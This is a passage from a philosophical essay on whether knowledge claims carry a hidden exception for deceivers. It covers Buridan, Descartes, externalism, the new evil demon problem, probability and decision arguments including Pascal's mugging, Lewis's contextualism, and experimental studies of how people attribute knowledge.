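Gyula Klima, in *The Anti-Skepticism of John Buridan and Thomas Aquinas*, thinks that this way of handling sceptics works only after one has conceded a great deal to them, mainly that an experience could be exactly the same without its object. On one reading of Aquinas, a mind that perceives a stone takes on the stone's form, which leaves no gap between the two for a deceiver to exploit. Klima may be right that it is better to refuse the concession at the outset. But someone who does not believe in such forms needs another reason to refuse it, and Buridan's answer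 is useful to people who have no such reason.

### Moral certainty and the laboratory

Descartes claimed something close to Buridan's middle grade for his physics at the end of his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). He had explained magnets, fire and much else by the motions of particles too small to see. In Part IV, section 204, he admits that the true causes could be different, just as two clocks can look alike and keep equally good time with different wheels inside. In section 205 he claims "moral certainty" for his explanations, meaning that they are certain enough for the conduct of life, even if they are uncertain in relation to God's absolute power.

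Descartes gives the example of a letter in cipher. Someone guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and this turns the message into sensible Latin. The reader will be sure that this is the key. The writer could still have used another key and meant something else, but Descartes thinks this incredible, particularly if the message is long. He finds it equally hard to believe that so many facts about nature would fit a few principles if the principles were false. In section 206 he claims more than moral certainty for some of his results, again relying on a God who does not deceive.

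Each additional word of the cipher that comes out as good Latin makes a coincidence less likely. The extra words do not make it less likely that a very clever writer designed the message to produce good Latin under the wrong key, because such a writer would have made sure that every word came out. Moral certainty therefore protects us well against chance, but it still needs an exception for an expert and determined deceiver.

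J. B. S. Haldane, a twentieth-century geneticist and an atheist, made the same exception. The quotation site WIST records him as saying that when he sets up an experiment, he assumes that "no god, angel, or devil" will interfere with it. He thought his success as a scientist had justified the assumption. That success is some evidence against a devil who spoils experiments at random, since such a devil would have made a mess of his results, but it is no evidence against one who wanted him to succeed and draw the wrong conclusions. Buridan believed that God could interfere and Haldane believed that there was no God, yet they would have run the same experiment and reported the same result.

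### Two places to put the exception

The cook might say either of two things:

- I know that, if no being is misleading me, the water is at 80 degrees.
- If no being is misleading me, I know that the water is at 80 degrees.

In the first sentence, the qualifier is part of what she knows. In the second, if nobody is deceiving her, she knows the plain fact about the water.

The first sentence claims less. If a deceiver is at work, the conditional "if no being is misleading me, the water is at 80 degrees" is still true in the logician's sense, because its "if" clause is false. A deceiver therefore cannot falsify it. But the cook needs to know the water's temperature, and to infer that from the conditional she must add that no being is misleading her. Nicholas's question to Bernard then applies to her as well. The conditional isn't beyond all doubt either, since it could be false without any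 deceiver if her thermometer is cracked. An infallibilist would therefore deny that she knows even the qualified conclusion.

A deceived cook who asserts the conditional is right, but only by luck. Her case resembles one that the philosopher Edmund Gettier described in 1963. A man has strong but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, having picked the city at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most philosophers agree that the man's belief is true and reasonable but isn't knowledge. The deceived cook also has strong but misleading evidence, in her case about the water, and her qualified conclusion is true because of the deceiver, as the man's is true because Brown is in Barcelona.

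Buridan seems to have had the second sentence in mind. He says without qualification that he knows the sun is bright. Then he supposes that he goes on believing this all day, and that at nine o'clock God removes the sun's light without his noticing. He holds the same belief just as firmly, but after nine o'clock it is no longer knowledge, because it is no longer true. At eight he knew simply that the sun was bright. The common course of nature was a condition of his knowing it, and he did not have to check whether the condition held.

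Buridan's position is a form of externalism about knowledge. Zupko compares it to reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. But Zupko warns against crediting Buridan with the modern theory, because Buridan cared more about how we come to know things than about how to defend a claim to know them.

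Externalism is most persuasive when it starts with ordinary knowers. A dog can know where its bowl is, and a small child can know that it is raining, though neither could defend the claim. If the cook's eyes and thermometer are in fact a good guide to the temperature, she is at least as well placed to know it as the child is to know that it is raining. The sceptic is right that she cannot prove they are a good guide, but it follows only that she cannot prove she knows. To show that she doesn't know, the sceptic would have to show that a deceiver exists or that her senses are unreliable for some other reason. The sceptic also relies on reason, which nobody has certified either. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Klima quotes, asked why he should trust reason more than perception when "they came both out of the same shop."

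The weak point is that the exception returns when we ask what someone knows. The cook can say that the water is at 80 degrees, but if someone asks whether she knows it, she seems able to say only that she does unless a being is deceiving her. Barry Stroud made this objection in a later essay, arguing that an externalist who wants to understand human knowledge in general can conclude only "if my theory is true, I know." An astrologer could say the same about astrology. The externalist can answer that we have good evidence that perception is reliable and astrology is not. But that evidence comes from perception, so it will not persuade anyone who already doubted perception.

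This result may be acceptable for the cook. Most of what people say is about things like water, trains and drawers, and on this view they can say it without the qualifier. They need the qualifier only when they make claims about their own knowledge, which they do much less often.

An externalist must also say whether the cook knows that there is no deceiver. Zupko thinks Buridan would presumably say that one can know there is a stone without knowing that the world is a normal one. That amounts to giving up closure, and it raises the same problems that Dretske and Nozick faced. An externalist who keeps closure must say instead that the cook knows there is no deceiver, although she has never looked into it and would not know how to.

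### The reasonable victim

Externalists about *knowledge* can easily explain what the demon's victim lacks. The victim's beliefs are false, so they aren't knowledge. It is harder for externalists to claim that the victim's beliefs also lack justification. In 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen asked readers to imagine someone whose mental life is, from the inside, just like ours, but whom a demon radically deceives. *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem* calls such a person our "perspectival duplicate". Lehrer and Cohen maintained that the duplicate's beliefs are as justified as ours. If the cook reasons well from what she sees, so does her duplicate.

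Reliabilists have trouble agreeing that the demon's victim is justified. Peter Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, starts from two facts. Beliefs that take experience at face value have some justification, and taking experience at face value reliably leads to the truth. Reliabilists use the second fact to explain the first. But in the demon's world, taking experience at face value almost always leads to error. If the victim is still justified, something other than reliability must explain why.

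A reliabilist can deny that the victim is justified, which is the first response listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, and still hold that the victim deserves no blame. In 1986 Alvin Goldman, who did most to develop reliabilism, proposed instead that justification depends on whether a process would be reliable in "normal" worlds, which don't include worlds with demons. Zupko thinks this suits Buridan, whose common course of nature could hold in many possible worlds. The proposal correctly implies that the victim is justified, but Goldman saw that it also makes reliability in the actual world irrelevant to justification. That removes much of what made reliabilism attractive, since a process could then justify beliefs in a world where it almost never got anything right.

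Thomas Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, argues that the demon's victims are reasonable by comparing the demon to a murderer who frames the butler. The murderer plants the butler's fingerprints on the weapon and his DNA at the scene. This plan depends on the investigators being rational. If they chose their suspects out of racial prejudice, the murderer would do better to draw attention to the butler's ethnicity than to plant evidence. Investigators who follow the planted evidence to the butler are reasonable, although they are wrong. Kelly thinks the demon does to all of our beliefs what the murderer does to one. His investigators are in the same position as Buridan's magistrate, who was reasonable but mistaken when he hanged an innocent man.

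The comparison is imperfect because the investigators in the framing case know many facts, such as that the butler's fingerprints really are on the weapon. The demon's victim knows no such facts, because there may be no weapon and no fingerprints. Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, holds that our evidence consists of exactly what we know, so on his view the victim has much less evidence than the investigators. One could reply for Williamson that the victim at least knows how things appear. Kelly objects that people rarely form beliefs about appearances. Two victims might respond equally well to what they seem to see and both believe "there is a red wall," though only one also forms the belief "there appears to be a red wall." It would be strange to call that victim reasonable and the other not.

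Kelly therefore allows experiences to be evidence alongside known facts. His example is a headache, which seems to justify my belief that I have one, even though a headache is not a piece of knowledge. If that is right, the deceived cook's experience of a thermometer at 80 degrees is evidence. The undeceived cook has that evidence too, plus the fact that the thermometer reads 80. She has more evidence than the victim, but the victim has enough to be reasonable. Kelly sees nothing odd in this, since most of us could lose a good part of our evidence about our families and still reasonably believe what we do about them.

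If Kelly is right, whether we know a conclusion depends on whether there is a deceiver, but whether it is reasonable to believe it does not. "It is reasonable to believe that the water is at 80 degrees" then needs no qualifier, since it would be true even of someone who is being deceived. This will not satisfy a sceptic who argues from underdetermination, because Kelly assumes that we are reasonable and argues that the deceived person is too, while that sceptic thinks that neither we nor the deceived person are reasonable.

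### What "unless" costs

A defender of the qualifier also has to show that it does no harm, and here some arithmetic helps. Let C be the cook's conclusion that the water is at 80 degrees, and D the hypothesis that a being is deliberately misleading her about it. "C unless D", read as the logician reads it, is the same as "C or D". Its probability follows from the ordinary rule for "or":

P(C or D) = P(C) + P(D) − P(C and D)

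So the qualified conclusion can be more probable than the plain one by at most P(D), the probability that a being is deliberately misleading us. If P(D) is very low, the qualifier makes very little difference.

Suppose that thermometers like the cook's are right 95% of the time when nobody is interfering, so that P(C given not-D) is 0.95. Let P(D) be one in a million, leaving aside for now where such a number could come from. Suppose also that C is false if D is true. Then:

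P(C) = 0.95 × 0.999999 = 0.94999905

P(C or D) = 0.94999905 + 0.000001 = 0.95000005

The qualifier raises the probability by exactly one in a million. The probability that C is false for some ordinary reason, such as a bad thermometer or a misread scale, is 0.05 × 0.999999, or just under 0.05. Ordinary error is therefore about 50,000 times as likely as deception. A cook who made a thousand such readings should expect about 50 to be wrong through ordinary error, and deception adds a thousandth of one reading to that number. If she has a minute to improve her conclusions, she should use it to check the thermometer.

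The figures look different if a deceiver is likely.

| P(D) | P(C) | P(C or D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.94999905 | 0.95000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.9405 | 0.9505 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.995 |

As a deceiver becomes more probable, the qualified conclusion becomes more probable and the plain conclusion much less probable. A cook who is 99.5% sure that the water is at 80 degrees unless a being is misleading her may be nearly certain that it isn't at 80 degrees. The qualifier is harmless only if P(D) is low, and a high probability for "C unless D" doesn't show that P(D) is low. P(C given not-D) is 0.95 in every row. Someone who wants to report how good the thermometer is, whatever the chance of a deceiver, should report that number.

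The qualifier also matters more when ordinary error is very rare. If a deceiver would make C false, then C can never be more probable than 1 − P(D), which here is 0.999999, however many thermometers the cook uses. If repeated measurement reduces the chance of ordinary error to one in ten million, the deceiver, at one in a million, is ten times as likely as ordinary error to be the reason she is wrong. Few people need to consider this, but anyone who claims odds of a trillion to one on an empirical matter does.

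In *Advancing Certainty*, the blogger komponisto (2010) argues against what he calls "quantitative Cartesian skepticism", the view that a probability such as 10<sup>−50</sup> is always too bold for human beings because our whole model of the world might be wrong, and we might even be brains in vats. He answers that doubt about a calculation needs reasons as much as the calculation does. He is right that vague unease isn't a reason, but any credence in a deceiver who would make the calculation misleading is one, and it limits how small the probability can be. One of his readers made this point about a murder case. No evidence could push the probability of a suspect's guilt down to certain absurdly small numbers, because there is a greater chance that someone has built a computer simulation just to mislead you about the case.

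Even then, ordinary deceit is usually more likely than the exotic kind. Another reader of komponisto imagines seeing a marble statue wave its arm, which physics allows but makes extremely improbable. A likelier explanation is an elaborate prank in which somebody sawed the arm off a duplicate statue and switched the two while your phone was ringing. The reader puts the probability of that at perhaps one in a million. A powerful being simulating you for amusement is much less likely.

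Each further exception makes the cook's conclusion safer but leaves a guest knowing less about the water. She could say that the water is at 80 degrees unless a being is misleading her, the thermometer has a crack, or she misread the scale. If the last two exceptions covered half of her ordinary errors, the probability of the qualified conclusion would rise from 0.95 to about 0.975. If she excepted every way in which C might fail, her conclusion would be "C unless not-C", which has probability 1 and gives no information about the temperature.

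This is a real danger for Buridan, because "every fire is hot in the common course of nature" would be empty if "the common course of nature" just meant whatever makes our scientific beliefs true. He avoids this by allowing that a generalisation can fail naturally. A cold fire with a natural cause would refute his belief about fire, and only a miracle falls under the exception. A useful qualifier must leave room for the conclusion to be false when the exception does not apply. "Unless a being is deliberately misleading us" easily meets this test, since a cracked thermometer can lead us to a false conclusion when nobody is deceiving us.

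### Acting on a qualified conclusion

The qualifier could still do harm if it changed what people ought to do. A small probability can matter to a decision, which is why people insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down. So the cook might wonder whether to take precautions against a deceiver.

Suppose she is choosing between taking the pan off the heat now (A) and leaving it on (B). If there is no deceiver, A is better by 10 units of whatever she cares about. If there is a deceiver, the results of both acts are up to the deceiver. The difference in expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is:

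EV(A) − EV(B) = [1 − P(D)] × 10 + P(D) × (advantage of A if there is a deceiver)

The cook has no idea what the deceiver wants. It could punish or reward her for taking the pan off, and it could do either for leaving it on. If she thinks these rewards and punishments are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out, and the last term is zero. With P(D) at one in a million, A is better by 9.99999 units. Even if P(D) were 0.9, A would still be better by 1 unit, so the possibility of a deceiver doesn't change what she should do.

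Fire insurance is different because fires destroy houses, not premiums, so the cook knows which act protects her. Similarly, if she suspects her brother of rigging the thermometer, she can borrow another. But nothing she could buy or do would protect her from a being who controls everything she sees. The cancelling depends on her having no idea what the deceiver likes or dislikes. Someone with reason to think that a powerful being hated boiled water ought to take that into account.

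Many philosophers base their reply to the sceptic on action. One version compares the outcomes of trusting our senses and of not trusting them. If the world is real, trust brings us food, friends and science, and distrust brings us nothing. If a deceiver controls everything, we get no knowledge of the world either way. Trust therefore seems to do at least as well in both cases and much better in one. But someone who distrusts the senses in a deceiver's world avoids many false beliefs, so a person who hated error enough would not agree that trust does at least as well there.

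In *Pragmatic Skepticism* (2018), Susanna Rinard explores a version that concedes much more. Her "Pragmatic Skeptic" accepts the sceptic's arguments that we lack good evidence for our ordinary beliefs and that they do not amount to knowledge, but thinks we should keep them for good practical reasons. The cook would go on believing that the water is at 80 degrees because her dinner depends on it, while admitting that she has no good evidence about the water at all.

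The Pragmatic Skeptic avoids the usual objection to pragmatic replies, which is that they change the subject because scepticism may be ruinous in practice and still be true. The Pragmatic Skeptic agrees that it is true and asks only what we should believe in that case. It is harder to explain where the practical reasons come from. The cook thinks that believing the thermometer will get her a good dinner, but this is also an empirical belief, and by the Pragmatic Skeptic's own account she has no good evidence for it. She could hold that belief for practical reasons too, but she would then need a further belief about what holding it is good for. Practical reasons also seem to support wishful beliefs. If it cheered the cook up to believe that her burnt dinner was delicious, she would have a practical reason to believe it. Someone who keeps ordinary beliefs for practical reasons has to explain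 why the same reasons don't justify wishful ones.

The defender of the qualifier need not concede so much. Buridan holds that our evidence about fire is good enough for science, and he would keep his belief about fire even if it were of no use to him.

### Pascal's mugger

The cancelling argument is weakest when the stakes are enormous. Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) is a short dialogue about this problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised and named two years earlier. A mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum the next day. Pascal does not believe him. The mugger raises the offer, and finally claims he can use magical powers to give Pascal a vast number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly false, but he is committed to maximising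 expected value. He hands over the wallet because, however low he sets the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it.

The cook could meet a similar stranger, who claims to control all her experiences and threatens her with 10<sup>30</sup> days of misery unless she pays him ten pounds. She might try to cancel the threat as before, by supposing that an equally powerful being will punish her for paying, but with stakes this high the two possibilities must be almost exactly equally probable, and she has no reason to think they are. The stranger has said which act he will punish, and this could make punishment for refusing very slightly more probable than punishment for paying. If the difference is only 10<sup>−25</sup>, she should still expect 100,000 more days of misery from refusing than from paying.

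The cook might decide that there is a limit to how good or bad anything can be for her. If the worst possible outcome is a billion times as bad as losing ten pounds, then avoiding a threat with a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> is worth at most a hundred-billionth of ten pounds, and she can ignore it. But this means that beyond some point more misery hardly counts, which many people find hard to accept, especially if the misery is other people's. She might instead hold that bigger threats are less credible. If her credence fell at least as fast as the threat grew, the stranger would gain nothing by adding zeros. It is plausible that her credence should fall somewhat, since liars can easily add zeros, but less plausible that a man who says "a quadrillion" is a million times less likely to be truthful than one who says "a billion".

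Small risks add up, which is a problem for the simpler policy of ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, say one in ten billion. If a kettle had a one in a hundred billion chance of killing someone each time it boiled, its manufacturer could ignore the risk every time under this policy, even though a trillion boilings would kill about ten people.

Each of these policies has problems, but the qualifier does not cause them. The stranger's threat is just as strong against someone who says without qualification that the water is at 80 degrees, if they give some credence to powerful beings and weigh outcomes as Pascal does. Refusing to mention the deceiver would not help. The cook would have to give the deceiver no credence at all, which is a much stronger position than thinking the deceiver too unlikely to mention.

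## The case for leaving it unsaid: deceivers may properly be ignored

Hardly anyone who reads a thermometer mentions deceivers. Someone who thinks the qualifier is true but harmless can explain this by saying that deceivers are too unlikely to be worth mentioning. Other philosophers go further and hold that someone reading a thermometer may ignore deceivers altogether. On their view, knowing something requires ruling out only some of the ways we could be wrong. They call the possibilities we must rule out "relevant alternatives", and they think that a deceiver normally isn't one.

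In Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970), a visitor looking at a zebra in a zoo has to rule out a giraffe or an antelope, which a glance at the stripes does, but not a mule painted to look like a zebra. Dretske counts an alternative as relevant only if it might have come about in the existing circumstances. If an ordinary zoo had not put a zebra in the pen, it would have put some other animal there, not a disguised mule.

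Unusual surroundings can make a strange alternative relevant. Alvin Goldman (1976) illustrates this in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* with a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones. Most people would say the driver knows he is seeing a barn, but would no longer say so after learning about the fakes, although his eyesight and the barn are the same either way. By this reasoning, a cook in a town full of rigged thermometers might not know the temperature of her water, even if her own thermometer was sound and she had never heard of the others.

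Dretske thought that the visitor doesn't know the animal isn't a painted mule, so he gave up closure. Gail Stine (1976) kept closure. She held that in an honest zoo the visitor does know it isn't a painted mule, and needs no particular evidence for this, because nobody there has to take the hypothesis seriously. It is odd that someone could know a thing just because they have no need to consider it. David Lewis accepted this result and tried to explain why it sounds odd.

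### Lewis's whispered exception

In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) thinks it absurd to deny that we know a great deal, but it also sounds contradictory to him to say "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." Such possibilities are everywhere if we count hallucinogens in the tap water, conspiracies and the devil. We seem forced to choose between fallibilism and scepticism, and Lewis calls both mad. He would choose fallibilism if he had to, but he thinks he can just barely avoid the choice.

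Lewis proposes that a person knows that P if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, "Psst! – except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". People often restrict the word "every" without saying so. Someone in a pub who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, doesn't mean every glass in the world. Lewis thinks that "know" contains a hidden "every" that we restrict in the same way.

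Lewis counts a possibility as eliminated only if the person's experience or memory would have been different in it. The cook's experience eliminates any deceiver who would have given her a different experience, but not a narrow deceiver who would have given her exactly this one. Let U be the set of possibilities in which her experience and memory are as they actually are, and R the set of possibilities that we are not properly ignoring. Then she knows that P if and only if P is true in every possibility that belongs to both U and R. The possibility of the narrow deceiver is always in U, so whether it undermines her knowledge depends on whether it is also in R.

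| Possibility | While she cooks | Once a guest mentions deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| The water is at 60 and the thermometer reads 60. | Eliminated, since she would see a different reading | Eliminated |
| The water is at 60 but a crack makes the thermometer read 80. | Not eliminated, but properly ignored if the thermometer is sound and she has no reason to doubt it | The same, unless the guest brings up cracks too |
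| The water is cold but a being holds the column at 80. | Not eliminated, but properly ignored if no such being is at work and she has no reason to suspect one | Not eliminated, and no longer ignored |

### The rules for ignoring

Without limits on what people may ignore, knowledge would be too easy to attain. Lewis's first limit is the Rule of Actuality, under which nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case. If a being really is holding the column at 80, the cook doesn't know the temperature, however sure she is, and anyone who credits her with knowledge is mistaken. She may be unable to tell whether she is breaking this rule, so Lewis's theory is externalist, as Buridan's was.

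Under the Rule of Belief, a person may not properly ignore a possibility if they give it, or ought to give it, a high enough degree of belief. The necessary degree may be lower when more is at stake. Lewis's jurors may ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the fatal shot, even though convicting an innocent person would be terrible. They could not ignore it if the world's greatest dog-trainer had been the victim's mortal enemy. For the same reason, the cook may ignore the possibility that a being who has left no trace is misleading her, but not the possibility that her brother is, if he has rigged her thermometers before.

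The Rule of Resemblance extends these limits to any possibility that saliently resembles one we may not ignore. This is why nobody knows that their lottery ticket will lose. Each ticket's winning is very like the winning of the ticket that actually wins, which the Rule of Actuality forbids us to ignore. In another of Lewis's examples, a deceiver destroys someone's knowledge before deceiving them about anything. Donald is in San Francisco, as his friend believes, but he is writing letters for an accomplice to post from Italy. The friend hasn't seen any of them yet. Lewis says the friend still doesn't know where Donald is, because the facts too closely resemble a situation in which Donald is writing from Italy.

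This rule creates a difficulty for Lewis. The cook has the same experience in every possibility that her experience leaves open, so each one resembles the actual situation in at least that respect. If that resemblance counted, she could never ignore a narrow deceiver. Lewis says that he never meant the rule to cover this resemblance, but he admits that the exception seems ad hoc and that he doesn't know how to reformulate the rule without it. A sceptic will point out that his one unexplained exception is for the case in dispute.

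Other rules permit us to ignore possibilities. The Rule of Reliability lets us presuppose that perception, memory and testimony are working properly in a given case, so we may ignore a being who alters the cook's vision. Two Rules of Method let us presuppose that our samples are representative and that the best explanation of our evidence is the true one, so we may ignore Buridan's God, who heats every piece of iron that one person touches. The Rule of Conservatism lets us ignore what the people around us ignore, provided that everyone knows they do. The cook's neighbours presumably ignore deceivers, but she would not have this permission in a village where people blamed demons for spoiled dinners.

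All these permissions lapse when a prohibition applies, and it is unclear how much they add. Bernhard Salow, in *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge*, points out that we already ignore any possibility we aren't attending to, and do so properly if no prohibition applies. He suggests that the permissions may only describe what people do ignore in ordinary settings. If so, the theory gives the cook no positive justification for ignoring the deceiver, and she ignores it properly only because no rule forbids her to.

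### How a remark can end knowledge

Lewis's last rule, the Rule of Attention, is almost trivial. If we are not ignoring a possibility at all, we are not properly ignoring it. So when a guest asks how the cook knows that no being is misleading her, the possibility of a deceiver is no longer properly ignored. The cook's experience cannot eliminate it, so in that conversation it is false to say that she knows the water is at 80 degrees. Neither the water nor her evidence has changed, but "knowing" now requires ruling out more possibilities. After the guest leaves and everyone has forgotten the question, people can again truly say that she knows.

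On this account, every claim to know carries an exception that works only while it is unspoken. Lewis compares this to a room where everyone is silent. It is true that everyone is silent, but nobody in the room could truly say so. One of the cook's two ways of placing the exception was "If no being is misleading me, I know that the water is at 80 degrees," which seemed a modest version of Buridan's view. According to Lewis, this sentence is false when she says it, even if no being is misleading her, because she has just drawn attention to a possibility that she can't eliminate. Her plain statement that the water is at 80 degrees doesn't contain "know", so the guest's question doesn't affect whether it is true.

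Lewis can also keep closure. While nobody is thinking of deceivers, the cook knows that she has hands and also knows that she isn't a handless victim. But she can't claim to know the second, because doing so would bring deceivers to mind and she would no longer know it. The sceptic's argument seems to refute closure only because the setting changes halfway through. Lewis gives an example. Someone says "pigs fly", and then, truly, "what I just said had fewer than three syllables". If they then add "what I just said had fewer than four syllables", this is false, because "what I just said" now refers to the longer sentence. It doesn't follow that a number can be less than three without being less than four.

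The truth of a knowledge claim depends on what the speakers are attending to, not on what the person they are discussing is attending to. Lewis imagines detectives who conclude that a suspect knew he was open to blackmail. They can be right even if the suspect is a professional sceptic who never ignores any possibility. So two guests in the dining room could truly say that the cook knows the temperature while a philosopher beside the stove truly says that she doesn't.

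Allowing people to ignore some possibilities might seem to encourage stubbornness. If the cook knows that the water is at 80 degrees, then any evidence against this is misleading, and it seems that she may dismiss it. Saul Kripke raised this puzzle about knowledge in general. Suppose her brother now confesses that he rigged the thermometer. Lewis would say that the confession draws attention to a possibility of error, so she no longer knows the temperature and therefore may no longer dismiss what her brother says.

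Checking is still worthwhile on Lewis's view, because knowledge is better the more it rests on eliminating possibilities and the less it rests on ignoring them. If he looks round his study without finding his cat Possum, he may know that Possum isn't there, but he would know it better if he also opened the desk drawers. He could never eliminate the possibility that a demon had made Possum invisible. A second thermometer would improve the cook's knowledge in the same limited way. Lewis concedes that hardly any of our knowledge is as good as we might wish, and that to that extent the sceptic will always be right.

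### The sceptic who keeps talking

Many philosophers think Lewis gives the sceptic too easy a victory. On his account, a sceptic need only mention a demon and everyone who hears stops knowing where their hands are. His account also implies that imaginative people know less than dull ones, which he accepts. A fallibilist could avoid both results by changing the exception to cover whatever we *could* properly have ignored. The cook would then keep her knowledge however long the guest talked about demons.

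Lewis calls this a standoff. He wanted to explain why the sceptic's argument seems irresistible while we are listening to it, and someone who never finds it persuasive has nothing to explain. But the fallibilist can explain this too, since an argument may be persuasive without being sound. Lewis also describes how people can go back to ignoring a possibility after someone raises it. If a person mentions the butler as a suspect by mistake, everyone can agree to talk as if nobody had, and soon they really will be ignoring him. Jurors may try to do the same with a far-fetched suggestion from the defence, though Lewis says there may be no definite answer to whether they know anything in the meantime.

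Lewis tries to soften this result by imagining two philosophers who discuss far-fetched errors on a walk through the bush but still know where they are going. He suggests that their minds have compartments. The one that handles philosophical talk loses its knowledge, the one that handles navigation keeps it, and a person knows whatever any compartment knows. Levi Spectre argues in *Compartmentalized Knowledge* (2018) that this undoes the theory. If the navigating compartment knows that they are walking, then by closure within that compartment it also knows that they have legs, and therefore that they are not legless brains in vats. The walkers then know this too, even while discussing brains in vats, although Lewis's theory was supposed to make such knowledge impossible for anyone attending to that sceptical possibility.

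Lewis could say that a person knows something only if every compartment knows it, but then the walkers would not know their way. He also cannot easily give up compartments, because under his definition, whoever knows each of many things knows all of them together. Spectre explains that John Hawthorne finds this hard to accept for someone who has written a long book. The author may know each sentence to be true, and also know from other people's books that this one probably contains a mistake. Compartments would allow the author to know each sentence without knowing that all of them are true. Spectre's argument seems to me decisive against the rule that a person knows whatever any compartment knows, but a contextualist could drop that rule and say only that "we know the way" is true when the walkers say it while navigating.

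### Standards and inquiries

Keith DeRose's contextualism relies on how strong a position a person must be in to count as knowing, rather than on a list of ignored possibilities. He suggested in 1995 that when people discuss whether someone knows a thing, the standard tends to rise until it requires sensitivity, the condition that Nozick placed on all knowledge. The cook's belief that she isn't a handless victim fails that condition. Discussing whether she knows this therefore tends to set a standard she can't meet, and by that standard she doesn't know that she has hands either. Because DeRose attributes the sensitivity requirement to the conversation rather than to knowledge itself, he can keep closure. His view also leaves people more room to resist the sceptic than Lewis's does, since the standard only tends to rise.

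Brian Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that whether someone knows something depends on the question they are, or should be, trying to answer. If they know it, they may take it as given when answering that question, and nobody can then object that it might be false. In his example, Anisa has read in a history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, and she normally knows this. Then she plays a game in which she chooses a red or a blue sentence, says whether it is true, and wins $50 if she is right. The red sentence says that two plus two is four, and the blue one gives the date of the battle. She should choose red, since history books can be wrong. But if she could take the date as given, blue would be just as good a choice. Weatherson concludes that she doesn't know the date while she is playing.

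Anisa also can't take the date as given when she asks how likely the book is to be wrong. She would be mistaken to reason that the battle was in 1415, that the book gives that date, and that the book is therefore right. She may still assume that there was such a battle and that printing came later. Some of these assumptions are probably less certain than the date, so no fixed probability separates what she may assume from what she may not. Weatherson compares this to courts that admit illegally seized evidence at one person's trial but not at another's.

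His approach suits the cook well. She may take the temperature as given and ignore deceivers while she decides when to add the eggs. But if she is asking whether a deceiver exists, she may not argue that nobody is interfering because the water is at 80 and the thermometer reads 80. If a guest mentions deceivers in passing, she may still ignore them unless she takes up the guest's question or ought to.

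Weatherson argues against adding "none of the above" to the possibilities in every decision to cover anything left out, because there is often no sensible value to give it. Someone planning a Super Bowl party can list the 32 teams that might win. If none of them wins, the league may have cancelled the game, which would ruin the party, or added an exciting new team, which would help it. He adds that a person who excludes nothing can't treat anything as evidence, because accepting that a thermometer reads 80 already excludes the possibility that it doesn't. Both points count against a catch-all exception in every inquiry, but they don't show that the cook may exclude a particular deceiver whose probability she can estimate.

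### Do people stop saying "knows"?

Contextualists rely on the claim that ordinary speakers become less willing to say that someone "knows" something once they hear how the person could be wrong. In the best-known example, DeRose's bank case, a man says he knows that his bank will be open on Saturday because he was there two Saturdays ago. In one version, his wife points out that banks change their hours. Several early surveys found that her remark made no difference to whether people said he knew. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) noted that these results threatened the whole debate, but they found an effect when they used a personal anecdote to make the possibility of error more vivid.

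In *Salience and Epistemic Egocentrism*, Alexander, Gonnerman and Waterman used a simpler story by the philosopher Jennifer Nagel. John looks at a bright red table under normal lighting and believes that it is red. A longer version adds that a white table under a red light would look the same to him, and that he hasn't checked the lighting. The researchers asked 40 people to rate from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that John knows the table is red. The average was 5.50 for the short version and 3.78 for the long one, a large difference (1.36 standard deviations). With 126 new participants, the averages were 5.19 and 3.69, also a large difference (1.26 standard deviations).

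Nagel thinks the drop occurs because readers unconsciously attribute their own worry about the lighting to John and then blame him for not acting on it. This explanation doesn't require "know" to change its meaning. If she is right, it should hardly matter whether the story says John has thought of the red light. Alexander and colleagues tested this with 187 people and four versions of the story, and found averages between 3.50 and 3.93 with no significant differences. In another group of 93, those who thought John was considering the red light were less inclined to say he knew, but this accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The results fit Nagel's explanation but are far from ruling out others.

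Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, tested a wider range of stories, including some in which the narrator raises a doubt that the character has not ruled out. Participants rated the characters' true beliefs as justified but were less likely to call them knowledge. Wesley Buckwalter (2019), in *Error possibility, contextualism, and bias*, repeated the red-table study and retested one of these stories, about a shopper who couldn't tell a diamond from a fake. He also added one of Nagel's stories, about a station clock that could have stopped. He used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

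| Story | Participants | Average agreement that the person "knows", no error mentioned | Average agreement, error mentioned | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red table | 99 | 5.96 | 3.88 | 1.47 |
| Diamond | 201 | 4.44 | 3.70 | 0.43 |
| Clock | 203 | 5.87 | 5.34 | 0.41 |

So mentioning an error makes people less willing to say "knows", but the size of the effect varies greatly between stories. On average, people ended up undecided in the first two stories and still agreed in the third that she knew the time. Lewis's theory predicts a stronger effect, since a possibility that we attend to and can't eliminate should make the claim plainly false. Lewis could reply that participants read about the stopped clock and went on ignoring it.

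Buckwalter also found that readers of the longer table story were less sure that the table was red, though both versions say it is, and rated John's evidence lower, at 4.40 rather than 6.12. Statistically, such changes fully accounted for the drop in "knows". Buckwalter concludes that we need not suppose that the standard for knowledge shifts, because people simply think that John has worse evidence. His argument weakens the case for contextualism, but participants gave all these ratings together, so some may have lowered their opinion of the evidence because they had already decided that John didn't know.

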